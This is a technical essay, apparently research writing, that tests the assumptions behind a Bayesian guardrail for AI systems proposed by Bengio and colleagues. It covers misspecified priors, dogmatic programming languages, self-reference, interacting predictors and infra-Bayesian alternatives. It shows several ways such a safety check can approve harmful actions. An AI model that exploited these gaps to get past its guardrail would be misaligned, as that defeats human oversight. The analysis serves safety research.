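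Requirement 3.11, realizability, is that at least one causal model is correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it gives exactly $P^*$. Bengio and colleagues support this by arguing that the language is general, since it allows models of any length. They also appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any step-by-step calculation. They conclude that causal models of this kind could express every known scientific model.

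Requirement 3.32 is that every future variable must have the same causal mechanism as some past variable, so that what the system learns from old data applies to the future. Bengio and colleagues justify this by the constancy of natural laws.

This requirement gives less protection than one might expect. In the drug example, a single rule determines whether a patient has a severe reaction, based on chance and whether the patient carries the gene variant. The rule is the same for past and future patients, so the requirement holds. But if the data include no carriers, they show the rule's results only for non-carriers, and half of its possible inputs are never observed.

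### Danger according to the posterior

The safety theorem in the same paper addresses a different risk, that training produces a predictor that departs dangerously from $P_n$. The theorem groups all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from $P_n$. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most $C \times R$.

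Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small. Training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly favour dangerous answers. A serious harm would also require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes such a harm only if it misjudges 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, only a fraction of $10^{-20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. They stress that these figures are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

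The definition of "dangerous" matters here. A predictor $Q$ is dangerous if its use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a harm $H$, compared with a system that never answers, by more than a threshold $A$. The increase is

$$\ln\frac{P_n(H \mid \text{use } Q)}{1-P_n(H \mid \text{use } Q)} - \ln\frac{P_n(H \mid \text{never answer})}{1-P_n(H \mid \text{never answer})}$$

or zero if this is negative. Both probabilities come from the posterior $P_n$ instead of from $P^*$.

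Suppose that in the drug example the class contains the correct hypothesis but the data include no carriers, so the posterior average for a carrier is about 1% instead of 50%. Suppose also that a carrier who doesn't take the drug has a 0.5% chance of the same symptoms, and that the doctor gives the drug only if the system answers. The answer then raises the log-odds of harm by 0.7 under $P_n$, while the real increase is 5.3. With a threshold of 1, a predictor that reproduces $P_n$ perfectly counts as safe.

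The theorem doesn't rely on realizability, because it involves no comparison between $P_n$ and the world. The argument that dangerous errors are rare has the same limitation, since it covers only departures from $P_n$, not mistakes in $P_n$ itself. A mistake in $P_n$ can also cause many wrong decisions without any coordination between them. One missing hypothesis about the gene variant makes the posterior wrong about every carrier in the same way, which can lead to 10,000 wrong approvals. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave open whether $P_n$ captures the relevant hazards.

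Their guardrail also uses an estimate of the posterior average, where the 2024 paper's uses the highest estimate in the plausible set, so one alarming hypothesis with a weight of four in a million makes almost no difference. The guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm too much.

Even a predictor that matched $P_n$ exactly would need a further condition, which Bengio and colleagues call guardrail adequacy. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small risks can add up, as they did in the lever game. Suppose the probability of a disaster is one in 100,000 without the system, and each answer raises its log-odds by 0.01. If the increases add up, the probability is 18% after 1,000 answers. Guardrail adequacy therefore requires that, with $P_n$ as the predictor, the whole sequence of answers raise the log-odds by no more than $A$. The rule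 for single answers does not guarantee this, so designers have to check or assume it for each harm and deployment. Guardrail adequacy also uses $P_n$, so the carrier in the example above would not violate it.

### Which programming language?

The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in. This hardly matters for forecasting in the long run. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so changing the language adds at most a constant to the total log-loss.

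For systems that act, the choice of language can determine behaviour. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any habit that a program can carry out, they construct a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally while the agent keeps the habit, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. They then choose a language in which this hypothesis is very short. The agent keeps the habit as long as it expects a reward above some small level $\varepsilon$, so it never makes the observations that could refute the hypothesis. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. For example, an agent whose habit is to predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly would keep doing so, although random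 guesses would be right half the time.

Such languages are hard to exclude as contrived, because for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the dogmatic language makes every ordinary program only 7 bits longer. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller made a serious attempt to identify a natural programming language mathematically, but it failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. They also consider requiring a short translation to and from some reference language, but someone would then have to choose the reference.

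The sequential harm bound holds in every such language. If the true hypothesis is $c$ bits longer, the permitted $\alpha$ is smaller by a factor of $2^c$, and the guarantee stays the same. A guardrail that uses the posterior average has no such guarantee for actions without data. In the drug example without carriers, the odds of the correct hypothesis against the one that assumes a 1% risk for everyone stay at 1 to 250,000. In a language that shortened the correct hypothesis by 18 bits (a little over two characters of text) relative to its rival, the two would be about equally probable. The estimated risk for a carrier would then be 26% instead of 1%, which would change whether the guardrail approved the drug.

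Bengio and colleagues intend their prior to be broad and neutral, for example one that favours short descriptions, and they do not analyse deliberately manipulated priors. Leike and Hutter suggest that extra exploration can overcome a bad prior, but they note that the known agent that does this has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A guardrail is meant to block such actions.

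### What a real computer has to leave out

No program can calculate Solomonoff's mixture exactly, because that would require determining which programs eventually produce a given output. Running more programs for longer gives an estimate of $M(x)$ that rises towards the right value, but there is no way to calculate how much is still missing. Even short programs are too numerous to search. A 100-bit string is about as long as a dozen characters of text, and a machine that tested $10^{18}$ programs per second would need about 40,000 years to test all strings of that length.

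A more basic obstacle remains even for a computer with unlimited time for each forecast. Suppose a program calculates a Bayesian system's forecasts for a sequence of zeros and ones, and the world runs the same program and always produces the digit to which the system gives the lower probability (or a zero if the two are equally likely). A program can simulate this world, so a class of all programs should contain it. But the system gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first $n$ digits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. If the class contained this world with a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the system would give the first $n$ digits at least that probability for every $n$, which is impossible when $n = 1{,}001$. The same argument rules out every other positive weight.

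Every class whose combined forecasts a computer can calculate therefore leaves out some world that a computer could simulate. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem because no program can calculate its forecasts, so no program can reliably do the opposite of them. A world that contradicts the forecasts resembles an attacker who has a copy of a guardrail and searches for actions that it misjudges, so such a world may be less artificial than it seems.

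Bengio and colleagues reply that their claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and that a real system should use safety margins and decline to answer when it is too uncertain. A margin works if the designer knows how far the predictor can be from $P_n$, but they leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work. They also show that if the predictor converges to $P_n$ on the questions that arise in use, it will rarely be confident where $P_n$ is not. This result is an average over those questions, so after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. They compare these questions to the experiments in a new regime that overturn an established theory.

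### A predictor inside the world it models

A deployed predictor is part of the world, and its answers affect what happens. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that such a system cannot in general hold an exact model of its environment, because it is smaller than the environment and the model would have to include the system itself.

A small system can hold a complete description of a much larger world, since a few lines of code can define a simulated universe of any size. It is harder to work out what the description implies. If that takes as much computation as the world performs, the true hypothesis may be in the class without ever contributing a usable forecast.

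Bengio and colleagues deal with self-reference in two ways. First, they build their list of statements in levels, where each level adds statements about the predictor's answers to questions from earlier levels. The predictor can then reason about its own answers, and the list remains countable. Second, they treat each released answer as an intervention, a value set from outside, whose effects the predictor must forecast.

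Suppose a system forecasts traffic jams, and publishing a forecast $q$ lowers the probability of a jam to $0.8 - 0.6q$ because some drivers choose another road. Only a forecast of 50% remains correct after publication. But if all drivers avoid the road whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and a jam is otherwise certain, no single number is correct. Bengio and colleagues then let the program around the predictor choose the answer that comes closest to being consistent. The posterior stays well defined because consistency becomes an issue only when the program decides what to publish.

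### Predictors that model each other

The problem of self-reference is harder when the world contains other systems that also make predictions. Game theorists have studied this as the grain of truth problem. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that play in an endlessly repeated game converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use and plays optimally given its beliefs. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a class of strategies that satisfies the condition on priors, because the class must also contain the players' optimal responses to their beliefs about which strategies in the class the others use.

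Adding hypotheses to a class can destroy realizability. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's class contains the strategy the other actually plays. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response falls outside the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models.

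Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. When asked whether a program prints a 1 with probability greater than $p$, it answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. This removes the paradox of the contrary world. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to print a 1 than a 0, then does the opposite. Either definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

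Leike and colleagues use this device to construct a class that contains every strategy a program can carry out, along with the optimal responses to a wide range of priors over the class. An extended version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), adds an agent with consistent beliefs about its own behaviour.

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly. An algorithm can approach them, but there is no way to tell from its output when it is close enough. Even a grain of truth is not sufficient for good decisions in an unknown environment, because a Bayesian agent may never try a good action that it wrongly believes would do permanent damage. Leike and colleagues obtain convergence to equilibrium with Thompson sampling, in which the agent chooses randomly and so tries such actions often enough to learn about them.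 This exploration would be unacceptable for a guardrail if some of those actions really were catastrophic.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that include themselves in their hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a "universe" consisting of the agent and its surroundings, and the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents whose hypothesis class contains every universe that a program can simulate and satisfies the grain of truth condition. These agents can predict each other consistently. Realizability is therefore possible in principle for agents that model themselves, but the result applies only to ideal agents that no computer can run.

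These agents also treat their own actions as evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, two identical copies each expect the other to choose as they do, so both cooperate. LawZero's guardrail evaluates one answer at a time and holds the rule for all other answers fixed. Suppose a thousand banks use copies of the same predictor to decide whether to sell an asset, and a simultaneous sale would cause a crash. Each recommendation to sell adds almost nothing to the risk from the other 999, so checking each answer separately would allow all of them. The condition on the whole sequence of answers could rule this out for a single system, but Bengio and colleagues leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

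### Known science and the truth

Showing that a language can express every known scientific model does not establish Requirement 3.11. The same language can express Newton's mechanics, which is false for very fast objects, and every other theory that scientists have abandoned. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't establish the requirement either, because it is about what people can calculate by following rules. Whether a program can reproduce everything that nature does is a separate question about physics.

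A better argument is that the class also contains models that no scientist has thought of yet. If the world is computable, the class contains a correct model, whatever the state of science. One objection is that a pump's alarm rate could be a number that no program calculates exactly. Almost all real numbers are like this, because there are only countably many programs. If the alarm rate is such a number, realizability fails in the strict sense.

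This failure is harmless in practice. Suppose that over the whole period of use, the probabilities that a hypothesis $i$ gives to events in the data differ from the real ones by at most $\tau$. If $i$ were true, the probability that its posterior weight falls below $\delta P(i)$ would be at most $\delta$. The real probability is therefore at most $\delta + \tau$. For an alarm rate near 20%, rounding to 20 binary digits gives a $\tau$ of at most 0.0006 over a million runs, so a bound of 5% rises to 5.06%. Each further digit keeps $\tau$ within the same limit for about four times as many runs.

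The class therefore needs only a hypothesis that stays close enough to the truth for as long as the system is in use and gives nearly the right probability of harm for actions nobody has tried. A hypothesis with a rounded value for a known constant easily meets both conditions, but one that leaves out the gene variant does not.

A hypothesis close enough to the truth about the whole world would have to cover medicine, people, markets, other AI systems and how records get into the data. It would also need the right definition of "harm". Bengio and colleagues leave that definition to people and say that one robust enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. A program that simulated every particle might be accurate enough, but no computer could use it to work out whether a drug will hurt a particular patient. A usable model has to simplify, and if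 it must also cover the whole world, it has to assign probabilities to things it does not describe correctly. Hypotheses that cover only part of the world would avoid this, but they need a different kind of guarantee.

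## What can be guaranteed about possibilities no hypothesis describes?

Suppose a guardrail has to evaluate an action that nobody has tried in the present context. Let $P_0$ be the real process, and let $P_1$ be a process that behaves exactly like $P_0$ until someone takes this action in this context, and then always produces harm. Both processes give the same probability to every dataset that anyone could have collected so far, so a rule that calculates a harm bound from the data produces each bound equally often under both. If the bound is to hold with a probability of at least 95% under every possible process, it has to be 100% in at least 95% of the histories under $P_1$, because harm is certain under $P_1$, and therefore also in at least 95% of the histories under $P_0$. The guardrail would almost always block the action, even if it is harmless.

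Taken strictly, the argument applies to every action, because no context repeats exactly. Nobody has run the pump on this date before, but engineers run it anyway because they assume that the date makes no difference. Any guarantee that lets a guardrail approve an action needs an assumption like this to connect the past with the future. Realizability is a strong assumption of this kind, and weaker ones might still be enough to approve some actions.

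### A hypothesis called "something else"

A simple idea is to add a catch-all hypothesis to the list, covering everything the others leave out. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this to George Barnard, who doubted that anyone could list every hypothesis that might explain some data. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints their exchange, in which Savage calls a "something else" hypothesis quite workable, as long as one can believe in good faith that it is rather improbable.

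A catch-all hypothesis has no likelihood, because "none of the above" does not give the data any particular probability. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended against giving it a numerical prior either. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, follow this advice and leave both the prior and the likelihood unspecified.

To include the catch-all "something else" in a guardrail, however, the designer has to assign it numbers. Suppose the designer of the pump's guardrail gives it a fixed weight of 1% and cautiously assumes that it makes harm certain. After the ten runs with three alarms, the posterior average for a burst tank rises from about 5% to about 6%, so the catch-all adds roughly its own weight. But with $\alpha = 0.004$, the catch-all is always in the plausible set, so the worst-case bound is 100% for every action, including leaving the pump switched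 off. If the designer lowers its weight to 0.1%, it drops out of the set and has no effect, and no weight in between would make the bound only slightly more cautious.

The designer could also invent a likelihood for "something else", for example by treating each run as a coin toss. If the pump has a leaking seal, which sets off an alarm in 20% of runs, the truth is an instance of "something else". But the coin toss is still a false hypothesis, and it fits these data worse than Sound or Worn does, so a catch-all that starts at 1% typically leaves the plausible set after about seven runs.

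The catch-all is more useful outside the calculation. Someone who gives "something else" a probability of 1%, and uses a bound that holds with 95% probability if one of the listed hypotheses is true, can be at least $0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 94\%$ confident in the bound. However, the 1% is a judgement that no calculation supports.

### Adding hypotheses as people think of them

Wenmackers and Romeijn mainly study what should happen when somebody thinks of a new hypothesis. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the hygiene rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. With equal priors, the inspector should be 99.99997% sure that the kitchen breaks the rules. But five positive tests had a probability of only 0.03% even under that hypothesis, so the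 inspector starts to suspect that the test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

Ordinary Bayesian updating has no step for adding a hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a rule that gives the new hypothesis some of the catch-all's weight and preserves the ratios between the old ones. If the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated gets a prior weight of 1%, its posterior weight is 98%. The earlier near-certainty came from comparing two hypotheses and did not measure how well a third might fit the data.

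The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had derived a similar rule in 2013 from assumptions about rational choice, and called it "reverse Bayesianism". Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected in 2021 that learning of a new possibility can legitimately change the relative probabilities of two old ones. In the pump example, suppose an engineer realises that the valve might be sound and the alarm oversensitive, going off in 30% of runs. If this new hypothesis gets a prior weight of 10%, the ratio between the probabilities of the original Sound and Worn hypotheses after the ten runs stays the same. But the probability that the *valve* is sound rises from 27% to 41%, and the probability that it is worn falls from 63% to 51%. The rule can therefore hold for complete hypotheses and still fail for claims that several hypotheses share, and claims about harm are usually of this kind.

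The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the time as well as the accepted one did. He concluded that we should expect many of today's theories to have such "unconceived alternatives" too. Critics have replied that today's scientific community is much larger and searches more systematically, and that new theories tend to preserve the successful predictions of old ones. The second reply is reassuring about familiar actions but much less so about untried ones, because a new theory can preserve every successful prediction of the old one and still make different predictions about what nobody has tested.

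Stanford's argument also limits a reassurance that Bengio offered in February 2024. Bengio argued that an AI that had absorbed the whole scientific literature would foresee any harm that a person could predict from a plausible human theory. It would therefore miss only the theories that people also miss, but those are the theories Stanford was writing about.

### When new hypotheses keep arriving

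The philosopher John Earman worried that if every new theory draws its prior weight from a fixed reserve, later theories must start with less and less. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by not giving the reserve a number. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, showed that as a result, even after someone has added the true hypothesis, the system's forecasts may never converge on the truth if people keep adding false ones.

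Suppose a device produces a 1 with 90% probability and a 0 otherwise, and the true hypothesis is already on the system's list. Someone repeatedly adds a hypothesis that the next digit will certainly be 0, and each time the system gives it 20% of the posterior weight. Even if all the remaining weight is on the truth, the system then forecasts a 0 with 28% probability instead of 10%. Limiting the prior weight reserved for new hypotheses does not solve the problem, because people can tailor these hypotheses to the old data. After ten typical digits, a hypothesis that predicts every past digit perfectly needs a prior weight of only 1 in 200 to get more than 10% of the posterior. After 100 digits, a prior weight of about 1 in $10^{15}$ is enough.

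Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution gives new hypotheses no credit for old data. They treat each new hypothesis as if it had made the same forecasts as the system itself up to that point, and they take its prior weight from a limited reserve. The forecasts then converge on the truth whenever someone adds the true hypothesis, however many false ones follow. The drawback is that old evidence cannot support a new hypothesis, so the food inspector would have to start again with a 1% probability for contaminated strips and would need three more positive tests to bring it above one half.

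Sterkenburg and de Heide do not discuss harm, but a similar idea extends the sequential harm bound. Suppose the true hypothesis joins the list with a weight of $w$, and later additions take shares $p_1, p_2, p_3, \ldots$ of the total weight, which the designer has fixed in advance. Each addition shrinks the weight of the true hypothesis by a known factor, and between additions the original supermartingale argument applies. From the moment the true hypothesis joins, the bound therefore holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

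$$\alpha < \delta\, w\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

If the shares are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the product never falls below about 0.58, so the designer needs an $\alpha$ only slightly smaller than before. If every addition takes 10%, the product is about 0.00003 after 100 additions and approaches zero as more are made.

This relaxes realizability by allowing the true hypothesis to join the class later, rather than requiring it from the start. But there is no guarantee until someone thinks of that hypothesis.

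### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A more radical approach drops the requirement that hypotheses be complete. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this approach, called infra-Bayesianism, since 2020. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe quite well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but nobody can write down the probabilities for what the people in the house will do, especially as they may react to the robot's past behaviour. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the physics and leave the people's behaviour unspecified.

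Formally, a hypothesis $M$ assigns each action $a$ a closed convex *set* $M(a)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is always in the set. The real distribution may change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened, as if an adversary were choosing it. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true. The balls of distributions around a model are a special case of these sets, but here the system has to learn which set is right.

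If the agent knew the hypothesis, it would choose the action with the highest guaranteed reward:

$$\max_a \; \min_{P \in M(a)} E_P[\text{reward}]$$

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets new values before every pull. The second lever guarantees an average of at least 0.4, so the agent always pulls it. It would not switch even if the first lever paid out more often for a long time, because the mechanism could lower that lever's probability to 0.3 once the agent switched.

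The agent learns by a modified version of Bayes' rule. In the software that Aryal and colleagues built, each member of a set is a probability distribution with a scale factor and an added constant. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the update adds their expected reward to the constant instead of discarding it. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. If every set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

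### What the caution costs

Aryal and colleagues also ran an experiment with a trap. One of two levers pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a safe world, nothing else happens. In a risky world, each pull of the better lever can also lose the agent 1,000 points. The reported losses imply that this happens on about 1% of pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is better, but no probability to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows everything.

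| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior for "risky" | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior for "risky" | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior for "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret is equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse lever. The Bayesian agent lost roughly 15 points per run on average to catastrophes, which occurred in 1.5% of its runs, so the infra-Bayesian agent's extra caution lost more than twice as many points as it saved. That would change if a catastrophe were much worse than a loss of 1,000 points.

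This experiment does not test robustness under misspecification, although Aryal and colleagues present their work as a step towards it. Every agent's hypothesis class includes both the safe and the risky worlds. The Bayesian agent with the 65% catastrophe rate has a very bad prior, which is a different problem from misspecification, and the infra-Bayesian agent does well because the trap was already among its hypotheses.

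### Regret bounds and computation

The theory does cover worlds that no complete hypothesis in the class describes. Its guarantees limit the regret over $T$ rounds, which here means

$$T \times (\text{highest guaranteed reward under a true hypothesis}) - \text{expected total reward}$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved the first such bounds for a class of problems in which linear equations define the sets. Regret over $T$ rounds grows at most like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear. They also proved a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for tasks with several steps and a limited number of states, where the best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$.

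Neither result came with an efficient algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. The algorithm's regret again grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from an earlier $T^{2/3}$ bound. The paper also proves that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape when each round ends in one of several distinct outcomes, such as recovery, a mild reaction or death. In some of these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known.

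The main difficulty for a guardrail is that a regret bound does not bound harm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, a $\sqrt{T}$ bound would permit about 100 rounds in which the agent gets 0 although a reward of 1 was guaranteed, even ignoring the constants. The algorithms use these rounds to learn. Kosoy and Pathak's simpler method keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible and enlarges it when results fall outside. If the region contains no outcome for some action, the method tries that action to find out what happens, however dangerous it may be.

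Vague hypotheses also affect the two kinds of guarantee differently. An algorithm with low regret for every hypothesis in the class earns about as much as the *most favourable* true hypothesis guarantees, so including the hypothesis that allows every distribution does no damage. A harm bound has to use the *least favourable* plausible hypothesis, and under the hypothesis that allows every distribution, any action could be fatal. To approve any action, a guardrail would need a class that excludes such hypotheses but still contains a true one that is precise about the actions that matter. This requirement is weaker than realizability, but it may require almost as much detail about those actions.

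### Explanations of one part of the data

Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem, which is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. They want such bounds because a complete theory of all the data will usually be too large to work with. They hope these bounds would also remove the need for a single hypothesis that is right about everything.

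It isn't obvious how to weigh partial explanations against each other, because an explanation of ten observations has a much higher likelihood than an equally good explanation of a thousand. Machine-learning researchers have a method for this, often called "sleeping experts". An explanation's weight changes only when it makes a prediction. Let $m(z)$ be the weighted average probability that all the explanations making a prediction give to observation $z$. Each of them then has its weight $w_i$ multiplied by

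$$\frac{P_i(z)}{m(z)}$$

and the other weights stay the same.

The sequential harm bound still holds after this change, by a short argument that is not in the 2024 paper. Suppose explanation $i$ gives the correct probabilities whenever it makes a prediction. In those rounds, the expected value of $1/w_i$ does not increase, for the same reason as in the original proof. In all other rounds $1/w_i$ stays the same, so it is a supermartingale. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight $w_i$ therefore never falls below $\delta$ times its starting value. For each action, the guardrail can build the plausible set from the explanations that cover that action. If $\alpha$ is small enough and $i$ also gives the right probability of harm for the action, the bound holds, even if all explanations of everything else are false.

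Suppose we add a fifth explanation to the four hypotheses that assume a single reaction rate for all patients. It says that half of all carriers have a reaction, and it makes no prediction about anyone else. If its starting weight is 0.1%, $\delta$ is 5% and $\alpha$ is 0.00004, then in at least 95% of histories the bound for carriers never falls below 50%. This guarantee doesn't require a correct account of ordinary patients, whose bound still falls to 2% in the long run. With a 5% threshold, the guardrail then gives the drug to ordinary patients and withholds it from carriers.

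The process $P_1$ from the impossibility argument has a counterpart here, an explanation that covers only the untried action and makes harm certain. No observation changes this explanation's weight until someone takes the action. If the class contains such an explanation for every untried action, with enough weight to be plausible, the guardrail blocks every untried action. To avoid this, the designer has to leave these explanations out or give them weights below the cut-off, which means deciding before seeing any evidence which unprecedented disasters are too far-fetched to consider. Partial explanations let the designer make this decision separately for each part of the world, but the designer still has to make it.

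### Falling back on a safe action

A guardrail with a safe alternative can block every doubtful action. In the lever game, Bengio and colleagues end the episode when the guardrail rejects every lever, which harms no one. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent hands control to its mentor instead. With a default like this, the guardrail needs no guarantee about the unknown because it can block every unknown action, although this gives up whatever good those actions would have done.

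But doing nothing is also an action, and in a new context it is as untried as any other. The evidence that a default is safe usually comes from its record. If a pump has run at normal pressure on 3,000 days without an accident, the chance of an accident on a similar day is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound requires only the assumption that tomorrow will be like the earlier days, not a hypothesis about valves.

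Suppose the pump drains a mine that, after heavy rain, has a 10% chance of flooding unless the pump goes to full pressure. Full pressure has a worst-case risk of 40% and a posterior average risk of about 5%. A guardrail that rejects every action with a worst-case risk above 5% would then reject every option. It could instead choose the action with the lowest worst-case risk, but that would keep the pump at normal pressure even though full pressure has the lower average risk. LawZero's comparison with never answering avoids the deadlock, but it relies on the posterior average.

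A catch-all does not help with this choice. If "something else" has a weight of 1% and makes harm certain whatever the operator does, the average risk becomes about 6% at full pressure and 11% at normal pressure, so full pressure is still safer on average. The catch-all could reverse the order only if unknown dangers were more likely at full pressure than at normal pressure. An operator might reasonably believe this, since the pump has run at normal pressure for years. But that record does not cover tomorrow's conditions if it has never rained this hard before.
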